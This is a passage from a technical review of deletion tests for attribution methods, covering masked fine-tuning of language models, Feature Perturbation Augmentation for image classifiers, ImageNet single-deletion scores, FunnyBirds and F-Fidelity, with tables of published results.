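No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fine-tuned an instruction-tuned autoregressive model on masked prompts to test attributions, but several have trained autoregressive models with masks for other reasons. In *Mask-Enhanced Autoregressive Prediction*, Zhuang, Jia and colleagues (2025) used masking to help models find facts in long texts more reliably. They pretrained two 1.1-billion-parameter models, one on ordinary text and one with 15% of the tokens masked. The masked model averaged 47.8% on seven commonsense tests, and the ordinary one averaged 46.2%. This is a cleaner test of whether masking hurts performance than the Steerling-8B comparison, and it shows no loss at a light, fixed masking rate.

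Their fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B is less useful for deletion tests, even though it also improved the benchmark results. Each training sequence contains a whole example followed by a copy with 10% of its tokens masked. The model can look up the missing words in the original, so it doesn't learn what to predict without them.

Two papers on pretraining with limited data come closer to the training required for a deletion test. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds a second loss on a masked copy of each text, with a masking rate drawn at random. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) replaces random tokens with a mask and keeps the original tokens as labels. Both methods are meant to get more out of the same data, but the resulting models might also handle deletion tests well.

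Current explanation work often masks prompts without such training. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) both state that replacing a word with a mask token introduces no out-of-distribution artifacts. The results for the instruction-tuned Gemma cast doubt on this as a general claim. *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (2026) redacts parts of the prompts to a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters and finds that all its answers still have the right format. This check is useful, but a model can react arbitrarily to the gap and still give a well-formed answer. ContextCite, which *SelfCite* (2025) uses to find supporting passages, removes whole sentences. The remaining text is more natural, but the method can't score single words.

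Fine-tuning on masked prompts could also lead a model to memorise the answers instead of learning to be uncertain, and a deletion test on those prompts would then show little effect. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) fine-tuned four vision-language models on screenshots with a planted code hidden, and its measure of memorisation reached the maximum in all four. In a related result without masked training, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that ContextCite's scores shifted lower after fine-tuning. A test of masked fine-tuning would therefore need prompts that the model has not trained on.

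Long answers create another problem. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Japan and the model replies "The capital of Japan is Tokyo". If the tester masks "Japan" in the prompt but keeps the reply fixed, the model can still predict "Tokyo" from "Japan" in its reply. The deletion then lowers the probability of "Japan" but hardly affects that of "Tokyo", the token the user cares about. Masked training would not change this, because an ideal mask-trained model would also use the visible reply.

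## Image classifiers trained with zeroed pixels

Testers usually delete a pixel by overwriting it with a fixed colour, because photographs have no MASK token. In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators*, Brocki and Chung (2023) trained image classifiers on photographs with randomly overwritten pixels, then ran deletion tests on those classifiers. Their method, Feature Perturbation Augmentation (FPA), is the image counterpart of Counterfactual Training. With FPA, some attribution methods moved from the bottom of the ranking to near the top, a much larger change than Hase and colleagues saw for text.

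### How the training removes pixels

FPA alters about half of the training batches:

1. With probability 0.5, select the batch for masking. Otherwise leave it whole.
2. Draw a rate p₁ for the batch, uniformly between 0 and a maximum.
3. Go through the pixels of each image and set each one to zero with probability p₁.
4. With probability p₂, also zero a square that starts at the pixel, with a randomly chosen side length.
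5. Update the network using the original labels.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet and Food101 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| Maximum of p₁ | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| p₂ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Largest square | 3 by 3 pixels | 10 by 10 pixels |

Brocki and Chung chose these values after a partial search on CIFAR-10 and Food101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of dishes, and reused the Food101 values for ImageNet. The networks receive rescaled pixel values, so a zeroed pixel is mid-grey for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the average colour of the training images for Food101.

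The paper's description of step 4 is ambiguous. The text places squares only at pixels that step 3 has already zeroed, while the pseudocode can be read as allowing a square at any pixel. At the highest rate for ImageNet, the first version would hide about 38% of an image on average and the second about 52%. Either way, the networks don't train on nearly empty images, so a deletion curve that removes much more than that tests them on unfamiliar inputs again. The masked fine-tuning of RoBERTa avoided this problem by using every masking rate up to 100%.

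The closest earlier technique is random erasing, which Zhong, Zheng and colleagues introduced in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017) to make classifiers more accurate. It overwrites one rectangle, covering 2 to 40% of the image, in about half of the training images. This reduced the error of a strong CIFAR-10 classifier from 3.80% to 3.08%. Zhong and colleagues also tried deleting scattered single pixels, but this didn't improve accuracy, and accuracy fell further as the share of deleted pixels grew. FPA also deletes scattered pixels, so it is unsurprising that it lowers accuracy somewhat.

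| Accuracy on whole images | No masking | Random erasing | FPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 75.9% | 74.7% |
| Food101 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 81.5% |

Random erasing, which masks solid rectangles in the training images, took less compute but didn't prepare the networks for the deletion test. When Brocki and Chung deleted the least important pixels first, the score for the predicted class fell immediately and steeply, as it did for networks trained without masking. Attribution methods often pick scattered pixels, and random erasing doesn't train networks on images with scattered pixels missing.

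### The area between two curves

To score an attribution method, Brocki and Chung delete pixels in both orders and record the logit of the predicted class. A logit is the network's raw score for a class before it converts the scores to probabilities. They divide each logit by its value for the whole image and compute the fidelity score

A = ∫ [L(n) − M(n)] dn

n is the share of pixels deleted, L(n) is the logit when the least important pixels are deleted first, and M(n) is the logit when the most important are deleted first. A random ranking scores zero on average. The results are averages over 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 each for ImageNet and Food101.

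Samek and colleagues proposed in 2015 to measure the gap between two curves, one from deleting the most important features first and the other from deleting the least important first. If the classifier's unfamiliarity with deleted regions lowers both curves equally, the gap doesn't change. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, later found that rankings based on the gap vary less than rankings based on either curve alone. They ranked the same attribution methods with 40 test set-ups, which differed in the network, the stand-in for deleted pixels and the size of the deleted regions. Deleting the most important features first produced 17 different rankings and deleting the least important first produced 23, but the gap produced only 7.

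### A reversal on Food101

Like Madsen and colleagues, Brocki and Chung tested signed and unsigned versions of several gradient methods. The unsigned versions sum absolute values over the three colour channels. The signed versions multiply the gradient by the pixel's value and then sum over the channels. Integrated Gradients already includes such a multiplication. The table gives the fidelity scores on Food101, with each method's rank among the eight in brackets.

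| Attribution method | Standard network | FPA network |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 (1) | 31.3 (4) |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 (2) | 69.4 (1) |
| SmoothGrad times input, absolute | 23.7 (3) | 27.0 (7) |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 22.6 (4) | 29.4 (5) |
| SmoothGrad, absolute | 22.2 (5) | 28.9 (6) |
| Gradient, absolute | 15.5 (6) | 24.8 (8) |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 (7) | 67.7 (2) |
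| Gradient times input, signed | 8.7 (8) | 66.0 (3) |

The table omits a ninth method, absolute gradient times input, for which the paper lists exactly the same scores as for the absolute gradient. The two methods have different scores on the other datasets, so the match is probably a copying error.

Signed Integrated Gradients rises from seventh place to second, while SmoothGrad-Squared drops from first to fourth with its score unchanged. The 95% confidence intervals extend at most one point either way, so these changes are far too large to be noise from the choice of test images. Someone who used the standard network to choose a method would have rejected signed Integrated Gradients, even though it scores more than twice as high as SmoothGrad-Squared on the FPA network.

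Nearly all of the reordering is between signed and unsigned methods. The three signed methods keep the same order among themselves, and only absolute SmoothGrad times input changes position among the five unsigned ones. The other datasets show the same pattern. Signed Integrated Gradients rose from 14.0 to 59.6 on CIFAR-10 and from 15.9 to 61.8 on ImageNet, and after FPA the signed methods beat the unsigned ones on all three datasets.

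### Evidence against the class

Brocki and Chung attribute the reversal to the sign of the scores. Signed methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the class, so deleting the least important pixels first removes these pixels first, which should raise the logit. On the FPA networks, the logit did rise before it fell, and random deletion caused no such rise. On the standard networks, the logit fell from the start, presumably because the damage from unfamiliar gaps outweighed the benefit of removing evidence against the class.

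To see how much the sign can matter, suppose an image has four pixels that contribute +10, −7, +6 and +1 to a logit of 10, and that deleting a pixel removes exactly its contribution.

| Pixels deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, least important first | 10 | 17 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Signed, most important first | 10 | 0 | −6 | −7 | 0 |
| Unsigned, least important first | 10 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
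| Unsigned, most important first | 10 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

The area between the curves, divided by the original logit, is 1.4 for the signed ranking and 0.35 for the unsigned one, although both use the exact size of every contribution. If deleting any one pixel reduced the logit to zero, both areas would be zero and the sign would not help. This fits the Food101 results, where the signed methods gained a lot from FPA and the unsigned ones gained little.

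Brocki and Chung suggest that when positive and negative scores alternate between neighbouring pixels, the alternation describes the network correctly. Earlier researchers had often seen this pattern and thought it came from errors in the attribution methods. In a photograph of beef tartare, about 2% of the pixels had strongly positive scores and about 2% had strongly negative ones, and most pixels in both groups lay on the food.

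Their results show that the sign predicts how an FPA network's logit responds to deletion. It is less clear whether a negative pixel is evidence against the class, because a higher logit doesn't always mean higher confidence. If a deletion raises the logits of all classes by 5, the probabilities stay the same. Cai and colleagues describe a related case, in which a feature raises the logit of the right class but raises those of other classes more. Its score is then positive for the logit and negative for the probability. Curves of the predicted class's probability would show whether deleting the negative pixels makes the FPA networks more confident.

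The alternation also differs from what the theory of random masking predicts. An ideal mask-trained model should respond little to the loss of a few scattered pixels, since their neighbours carry nearly the same information. The FPA networks respond strongly to small sets of pixels, which suggests that they are still some way from this ideal.

### Three changes at once

Like Hase and colleagues, Brocki and Chung computed new attributions on each mask-trained network. The rise from 11.6 to 67.7 therefore reflects changes in the network, the explanations and the response to deletion in the test. We can't use it to judge whether signed Integrated Gradients explained the standard network well.

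The explanations probably changed. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, studied networks trained to withstand noise or adversarial perturbations (small changes to an image designed to cause errors). The gradients of these networks look different from those of ordinary networks, and tend to highlight the object rather than the background. The paper also proves that, for very small noise, a network's gradients follow the directions in which realistic images vary exactly to the extent that its output is unaffected by changes in other directions. Zeroing a pixel is a large change, so the proof doesn't cover FPA directly, but training on zeroed pixels probably has a similar effect.

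There may also be a simpler reason why signed gradient times input scores 66.0 with FPA but 8.7 on the standard network. The gradient times the input estimates how much the logit would fall if the tester set that pixel to zero, and the estimate is accurate only if the network responds smoothly. FPA trains the network on zeroed pixels, so it may make the estimate more accurate. In that case, the score rose because the method became a better explanation, and the low score on the standard network may have been correct.

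A crossed design would help to separate these effects. One would compute attributions on both networks and test each set on both networks. For signed Integrated Gradients on Food101, only two of the four results exist:

| Source of the attributions | Tested on the standard network | Tested on the FPA network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 11.6 | unknown |
| FPA network | unknown | 67.7 |

If the standard network's attributions scored around 60 on the FPA network, they must already have contained most of the information, and the old test failed to detect it. If they scored around 15, the improvement would depend on the new attributions, perhaps because the standard network's attributions were poor or because the two networks rely on different pixels.

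Interpreting a low score would require a second FPA network trained from another random seed. If its attributions also scored poorly on the first FPA network, then attributions would not transfer between networks, and the low score would be little evidence about FPA. If they scored well, the cause of the low score must be the standard network or its attributions.

The design still needs a way to change the test while keeping the network and its attributions fixed, such as deleting pixels less disruptively. Blücher and colleagues filled deleted regions of ImageNet photographs from the surrounding pixels and tested a standard ResNet-50. On their scale, which differs from Brocki and Chung's, gradient times input scored 0.05 with signed values and 0.19 with absolute values, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.23 and 0.24 respectively. Gentler deletion therefore didn't make the sign useful on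 a standard network, which suggests that much of the gain under FPA came from the new network and its attributions. The evidence is limited because they used 100 images and averaged the attributions within 25 regions per image, where alternating signs partly cancel.

Another option is to estimate how much damage the gaps themselves cause. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (Brocki and Chung, 2022) did this by deleting pixels from each image according to the attribution map of another, randomly chosen image. The borrowed map has the same kind of shape as the image's own map but no information about which of its pixels matter, so any difference between the borrowed map's two deletion orders should come from the shape of the gaps. Brocki and Chung used this difference to set an upper limit on the damage, and concluded that a standard ResNet-50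 could still give a meaningful ranking of four methods when they blurred up to 20% of the pixels. Nobody seems to have applied this estimate to the signed and unsigned methods on Food101, where it could show how much of the low score for signed Integrated Gradients came from the gaps.

### ROAR and worst-case masks

In Brocki and Chung's tests, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all beat a random ranking, though they had done no better than random under ROAR. Brocki and Chung attribute the difference to the known gap between the information left for retraining and the information the original network relied on. But FPA scores are measured on the FPA network, so they aren't direct evidence of what a standard network relied on either.

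Cai and colleagues give the sign a larger role in their explanation. ROAR deletes the highest scores first, so pixels with strongly negative scores remain. Many of these lie on the object, and the retrained network can learn to recognise the class from them. When they instead kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pixels and retrained, Integrated Gradients ranked first on all three small datasets they tried. Under ROAR, it had ranked anywhere from best to worst of the three gradient methods. This supports the view that signed scores contain useful information even for standard networks, although retraining again measures what a new network can learn.

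FPA trains on random masks, which doesn't guarantee that the network can also handle worst-case masks. Gradient methods select the pixels to which the network is most sensitive, so deleting those pixels may resemble an adversarial attack. In an example from *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog lost most of its score on a standard network after the 10% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest were deleted, but it looked almost intact. Some of the high scores for signed methods on FPA networks could have the same cause.

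One possible remedy is to combine masking with adversarial perturbations during training. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tested a similar combination on five image datasets. They measured how well the rankings of attribution methods agreed across images, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For four gradient-based methods, training on deletion-style masks alone raised agreement by an average of 0.3 points, adversarial perturbations alone by 3.9, and both together by 5.2. For four methods that work by perturbing the image, masks alone raised agreement by 9.0 points, while adversarial perturbations alone lowered it by 0.8.

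This fits the concern that masks alone offer little protection when pixels are chosen using gradients. But Gomez and Mouchère took their masks from the network's own activations rather than at random, so the masks could reveal the class. The combination also lowered accuracy on a dataset of bird photographs from 76.6% to 71.3%. Agreement between images doesn't show that a ranking is right, since a biased test can rank the same wrong method highest on every image.

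## ImageNet models fine-tuned with one deleted patch

Another way to avoid worst-case masks is to fix the deletions in advance instead of basing them on the explanation, as Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth did in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024). Their test deletes the same 16 patches of a photograph, one at a time, for every attribution method. This leaves so few kinds of masked image that fine-tuning can cover all of them. They call the resulting metric the in-domain single-deletion score.

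### Two rankings of the same patches

For each photograph, the test has five steps:

1. Divide the photograph into a grid of 4 by 4 patches.
2. Run the network on the whole photograph and record its logit for the target class.
3. Overwrite one patch with zeros, run the network again and record how far the logit falls. Restore the patch and do the same for each of the other 15.
4. Add up the attribution scores of the pixels in each patch.
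5. Rank the patches by the fall in the logit and by their summed attribution, and compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings.

If d is the difference between a patch's two ranks and n is the number of patches, the correlation (without ties) is

r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

It is 1 if the two orders agree, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The final score is the average over ImageNet's validation photographs. Here is an invented example with four patches:

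| Patch | Fall in logit | Rank | Summed attribution | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 1.0 | 2 | 0.1 | 3 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 |
| D | −0.5 | 4 | −0.2 | 4 |

The ranks differ by one for B and for C, so r = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8. Deleting D raises the logit, and the attribution method correctly gives D a negative sum. If the method discarded the sign of each pixel's score before summing, and the sums became 1.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, D would rank second and the correlation would drop to 0.2.

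The score depends only on the order of the patches, so doubling a network's logits doesn't change it. This lets researchers compare explanations across networks. In a gradual deletion test, the score also depends on how confident the network's outputs are.

### Birds with removable parts

The same group had already tried single deletions on artificial images. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses rendered images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The renderer can omit a bird's beak without leaving a grey hole in the picture. The training set has 50,000 images, and in half of them the renderer removed between zero and five parts at random.

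A bird with missing parts may fit several species, so the training target gives equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts. These targets are the ideal output of a mask-trained model, p(y | x_S). Photographs can't be labeled this way because nobody knows the true probabilities when part of the image is missing. Fine-tuning on photographs therefore has to keep the original label, and the network learns the probabilities from many examples.

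The FunnyBirds test removes one part of the bird at a time and correlates the resulting drops in the logit with the attribution inside each part. The correlation is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a published score of 0.5 means no correlation. Integrated Gradients scored 0.59 on a ResNet-50, which is a correlation of about 0.18.

### Matching the training images to the test

For ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained by others for 30 passes through the data. They left half of the training images whole and deleted one of 16 patches, chosen at random, from each of the others. Each of the 16 patches was therefore missing from 1/32 of the training images.

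The test has the same proportions of whole and masked photographs as the training. It compares the whole photograph with each of its 16 masked versions, so the whole photograph counts 16 times and each masked version counts once. In practice, the tester runs the whole photograph only once. Hesse and colleagues call this an exact alignment of training and test. That description relies on the standard assumption that ImageNet's validation photographs resemble its training photographs.

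For an ideal mask-trained model, the proportions of masks in training wouldn't matter. Real networks have limited capacity and training, so they learn common masks better than rare ones, but every mask in this test is common. A test that deletes patches one by one until none are left could produce any of 65,536 masks on the same grid, depending on the explanation. The single-deletion test uses only 16 masks, and the network has trained on all of them, so it doesn't need a statistical check like MaSF.

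The deleted patch is chosen at random during training, so the mask is independent of the class and leaks no information about it. Hesse and colleagues warn that this would not hold for more meaningful units, such as the outlines of objects, because the shape of the deleted region would then depend on the image.

### Accuracy with and without the worst patch

The fine-tuned networks classify whole photographs about as well as the original networks do. To check that the fine-tuned networks had learned to handle missing patches, Hesse and colleagues also deleted from each photograph the patch whose removal did the most harm. A photograph counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly no matter which patch is missing.

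| Network | Whole, before | Whole, after | Worst patch missing, before | Worst patch missing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.12% | 76.92% | 41.94% | 53.97% |
| VGG-16 | 71.59% | 72.07% | 36.39% | 46.31% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.43% | 82.74% | 57.92% | 64.55% |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 75.81% | 75.14% | 42.50% | 49.34% |
| BagNet-33 | 64.21% | 68.37% | 47.36% | 55.21% |

With the worst patch deleted, ResNet-50 lost 34 points before fine-tuning and 23 after, so training could repair about a third of the loss. The remaining 23 points presumably reflect missing information, for example when the patch contained most of the object.

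The accuracy gains on whole photographs may come from extra training rather than from masking. All these networks had 30 more passes through the data, and no control group had the extra training without masks. BagNet-33, which gained over four points, may not have been fully trained before fine-tuning.

### Comparing the original and fine-tuned networks

Hesse and colleagues ran three checks on whether fine-tuning had changed what the networks do. In each numerical check, they compared the change from fine-tuning with the difference between the original ResNet-50 and the original VGG-16.

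| Average absolute difference | ResNet-50, original and fine-tuned | VGG-16, original and fine-tuned | Original ResNet-50 and original VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the target class | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.133 |
| GradCAM attribution maps | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.193 |

For the third check, they picked random channels from the last convolutional layer (a channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern across the image) and displayed the photographs that activated each one most. These photographs were much the same for the original and fine-tuned networks.

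These checks rule out a drastic change. If fine-tuning had replaced most of what ResNet-50 had learned, the confidences and maps from before and after would probably differ about as much as those of two unrelated networks. But comparing against two different architectures is a lenient test, since they also differ in accuracy by more than four points. Comparing against two ResNet-50s trained from different seeds would have been stricter.

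An average can also hide large changes. A difference of 0.049 could mean that confidence moved by about five points on every photograph, or by 98 points on 5% of them and not at all on the rest. Two networks can give the same output for every whole photograph while relying on different features, if those features always occur together. The GradCAM comparison is some evidence against this, but GradCAM maps are too coarse to reveal a change in which pixels of an ear or a wheel matter. The channels show that the learned patterns survived, but not how much weight the final layer gives each one, and fine-tuning with a small learning rate would tend to preserve the patterns anyway.

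None of the three checks concerns masked photographs, where the networks differ by design.

### The order of the attribution methods

Hesse and colleagues evaluated 23 attribution methods, of which 19 can explain a ResNet-50. Two of the others work only on vision transformers, and two belong to networks built to be explainable. They also ran two older tests on the standard ResNet-50, one that deletes the same single patches without fine-tuning and one that gradually deletes the whole image. The table gives the scores of eight methods, with their ranks among the 19 in brackets.

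| Attribution method | Gradual deletion, standard network | Single deletion, standard network | Single deletion, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random start | 0.198 (15) | 0.261 (5) | 0.255 (1) |
| GradCAM | 0.537 (joint 1) | 0.342 (joint 1) | 0.236 (joint 2) |
| GradCAM++ | 0.528 (3) | 0.319 (3) | 0.213 (4) |
| Integrated Gradients, zero start | 0.162 (18) | 0.208 (8) | 0.196 (5) |
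| Layer-CAM | 0.523 (4) | 0.302 (4) | 0.192 (6) |
| RISE | 0.480 (6) | 0.192 (9) | 0.131 (7) |
| Integrated Gradients, random start, absolute | 0.273 (11) | 0.209 (7) | 0.125 (9) |
| Smooth GradCAM++ | 0.510 (5) | 0.220 (6) | 0.102 (12) |

GradCAM and related methods compute coarse maps from a network's convolutional layers, and RISE averages the network's output over thousands of random masks. Integrated Gradients starts its path from an uninformative image, which here is either all zeros or random pixel values.

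The single-deletion rankings with and without fine-tuning have a correlation of 0.89. Most methods moved by only a place or two, but Integrated Gradients with a random start rose from fifth to first, the version with a zero start rose from eighth to fifth, and Smooth GradCAM++ dropped from sixth to twelfth.

Integrated Gradients rose in the ranking because the scores of GradCAM and its relatives fell by about 0.11, while its own hardly changed. Of the 19 methods, 17 scored lower on the fine-tuned network, much as scores fell for Hase and colleagues' text classifiers. One plausible reason is that the fine-tuned network makes better use of the 15 visible patches, which would make the falls in the logit smaller and their order harder to predict.

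As in the experiments with zeroed pixels, attributions were computed separately for each network, so the explanations changed along with the test. For GradCAM, though, the two networks' maps were similar, which suggests that most of the drop in its score comes from the fine-tuned network's new response to deletions.

Fine-tuning also matters less here than the choice between gradual and single deletion. That choice alone moved Integrated Gradients with a random start from 15th to 5th on the same standard network. A single patch covers only about 6% of the image, so deleting it makes the input only mildly unfamiliar and leaves less for fine-tuning to correct. The 0.89 therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning would make so little difference in a test that deletes most of the image.

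The same holds for the sign of the scores. Brocki and Chung found that signed Integrated Gradients outperformed the absolute version only after training on masked images. With single deletions, the signed version already scored higher on the standard network, at 0.261 against 0.209 with a random start, and fine-tuning widened the gap to 0.255 against 0.125. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the sign describes the effect of small changes to the image better than that of large ones. To support this, they recomputed the attributions after every step of gradual deletion, so that each map was used to predict only the next small change. The signed versions of three gradient methods then performed best.

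### Stability

Five fine-tuning runs with different seeds gave almost identical rankings, with correlations of at least 0.996, so the changes in the table aren't an accident of one run. The stand-in for the deleted patch also made little difference. When the networks were fine-tuned and tested with the same stand-in, rankings with zeros had a correlation of 0.99 with rankings from random pixel values and 0.96 with rankings from a strong blur. In the gradual deletion tests of Picard and colleagues, by contrast, the stand-in changed the ranking. Fine-tuning may explain the difference, but so may the small size of the deletions, since Hesse and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the standard network.

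Rankings from grids of 4 and 64 patches correlated at 0.93 and 0.90 with those from 16 patches. With 64 patches, however, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to distinguish reliably.

The two benchmarks disagree on whether Integrated Gradients does better with a zero start or a random one, but this may be noise. On FunnyBirds, the zero start scored higher (0.587 against 0.562), the reverse of the ImageNet result. Hesse and colleagues attribute this to the difference between synthetic and real images. But they also report in the FunnyBirds paper that the score of Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50 changed by 0.022 between two training runs and by 0.032 with a larger test set. These changes are similar in size to the 0.025 gap between the two starts.

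### Redundant patches and low scores

Redundancy is a problem for single deletions too. If a photograph shows two identical teapots, deleting either one barely lowers the logit for "teapot", so an explanation that marks both as important gets a poor score. Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that every explanation simplifies the network and that no single degree of simplification is right. Their simplification assumes that the network processes each patch separately.

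This assumption helps explain the highest score in the study, 0.797 for BagNet-33. BagNet classifies small pieces of the image separately and combines the results, so deleting a patch removes little besides that patch's own contribution. B-cos, the other network built to be explainable, scored 0.314. BagNet's result is good evidence that its explanations predict the effects of single deletions, but the test suits its design.

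Leave-one-out, applied to the same 16 patches, gives the same answer as the test and so scores exactly 1. The score is more useful for judging methods that give finer detail than whole patches, but it doesn't measure whether that detail is correct, so a method that marks the wrong pixels within the right patch scores the same as one that marks the right pixels.

Low scores are hard to interpret too, because Spearman's correlation gives all 16 ranks equal weight. Suppose only one patch matters, and the falls from deleting the other 15 are tiny and in no predictable order. A method that ranks that patch first and the others randomly scores 0.18 on average. If four patches matter and the method ranks all four correctly, the average is 0.58. Hesse and colleagues take the best score of 0.255 as a sign that attribution methods need to improve, but part of the shortfall may come from patches whose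 order hardly matters.

In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) first reproduced the ResNet-50 scores of Integrated Gradients, getting 0.194 and 0.252 where Hesse and colleagues had 0.196 and 0.255. You then took the exact fall in the logit for every patch, discarded the sign, and scored the result as if it were an explanation.

| Network | Exact falls without their sign | Integrated Gradients, random start |
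|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.673 | 0.494 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.378 | 0.252 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.062 | 0.137 |

If deleting a patch always lowered the logit, the middle column would contain only ones. The low values mean that deletions often raise the logit, and on the vision transformer they seem to raise it about as often as they lower it. A method that reports only the size of an effect, not its direction, could not do well there. The transformer also loses the least accuracy of these three networks when its worst patch is missing. Its low attribution scores may therefore mean that its explanations are poor, or that single deletions change its output too little to rank the patches meaningfully. This complicates Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that more accurate networks tend to be harder to explain correctly, since the more accurate standard networks may also react less to a lost patch.

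You's results also show how much a method gains by using the test's own deletions. On ImageNet, KernelSHAP, run on combinations of the same patches, averaged 0.447 over the three networks, compared with 0.295 for Integrated Gradients with a random start. On FunnyBirds images, where the paper tested with two other ways of replacing parts, KernelSHAP averaged 0.299 and the sampling method RISE averaged 0.302. The paper therefore lists KernelSHAP separately on ImageNet. Its ImageNet score was still far below 1, perhaps because patches interact strongly, or because KernelSHAP deletes many patches at once and the networks were fine-tuned on images with only one missing.

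### Use since 2024

*DECAF* seems to be the most thorough later use of the ImageNet score. Other recent work on attribution still evaluates networks without fine-tuning them first. *DAVE* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for vision transformers, keeps the networks frozen and sets the least important pixels to zero. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on eight pretrained networks with standard metrics. Convenience is probably one reason, since fine-tuning one ResNet-50 took Hesse and colleagues about seven hours and each additional network needs its own run.

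More papers have used FunnyBirds, which comes with networks already trained on birds with missing parts. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses three of these networks unchanged, and *ConEx* (2026) adopts the benchmark's single-deletion score for concept-based explanations. *Tell me why* (2025) chose FunnyBirds partly because deleting pixels from ordinary photographs shifts them away from the training data. In *SIC* (2025), a new explainable classifier scored 0.72 on single deletions, between B-cos at 0.69 and BagNet at 0.76. These scores equal correlations of 0.44, 0.38 and 0.52 respectively, so BagNet leads by much less on whole bird parts than on square patches of photographs.

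## F-Fidelity and explanations degraded on purpose

Hesse and colleagues kept their test inputs similar to the training data by deleting one patch at a time. *F-Fidelity*, by Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), also limits how much the tester deletes, but it works with explanations of any size. They tried it on images, sensor recordings and text. To compare deletion tests, they damaged an explanation in known steps and checked whether each test ranked the damaged versions in the right order.

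### Deleting a random part of the explanation

F-Fidelity extends R-Fidelity, a test for neural networks that classify graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. An explanation of such a network is a part of the graph. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a dataset of molecules in which the group NO₂ causes mutations. The correct explanation has only two edges, so on its own it looks very different from the whole molecules in the training data. R-Fidelity therefore deletes a random sample of the edges in the explanation, by default about 10% of them, and averages the result over 50 draws. To test sufficiency, it deletes edges outside the explanation in the same way.

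Smaller deletions keep the input closer to the classifier's training data, but they also reduce the effect the test measures, which falls to zero for every explanation if the tester deletes nothing.

Partial deletion may not be enough, because some networks react strongly to even small gaps. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was right 73.2% of the time on whole images but only 41.8% of the time with a random 10% of the pixels set to zero. F-Fidelity adds fine-tuning and a limit on the total deletion:

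1. Copy the network, and fine-tune the copy on training inputs with up to a fraction β of the features masked at random.
2. Compute an explanation of the original network's output for a test input, and call the s highest-scoring features important.
3. Delete a random sample of the important features, by default half of them but never more than a fraction β of the whole input. Record whether the copy still predicts the true label.
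4. Do the same with the features outside the explanation.
5. Repeat the deletions 50 times and average.

The fine-tuning loss is

L = E[ℓ(f(x − m ⊙ x), y)]

Here ℓ is the usual training loss, y the true label, and m a random mask with a one for each feature to delete and a zero for each feature to keep. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. For an input of n features, the shares deleted inside and outside the explanation are

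α⁺ = min(α, βn/s) and α⁻ = min(α, βn/(n − s))

The defaults are α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Suppose an input has 1,000 features. If the explanation marks 100 of them as important, α⁺ is 0.5 and the tester deletes 50. If it marks 500, the cap lowers α⁺ to 0.2 and the tester deletes 100 instead of 250.

The test gives two scores, which play the roles of comprehensiveness and sufficiency but use accuracy instead of confidence.

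### Noise in known steps

Nobody knows the true ranking of GradCAM, Integrated Gradients and other attribution methods, so a deletion test can't be checked against it. Zheng and colleagues instead took one explanation and replaced increasing proportions of it with random noise, usually 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. A deletion test should rank these six versions by how much noise they contain. They scored each version at 19 explanation sizes, from 5 to 95% of the input, and combined the scores into one number per version. They computed Spearman's rank correlation between these numbers and the noise levels.

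When the tester deletes important features, more noise in the explanation should mean a smaller fall in accuracy, so a perfect test gives a correlation of −1 between the two. With six versions of the explanation, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives −0.94. Moving the clean explanation from first to fourth place and swapping the two noisiest gives −0.60.

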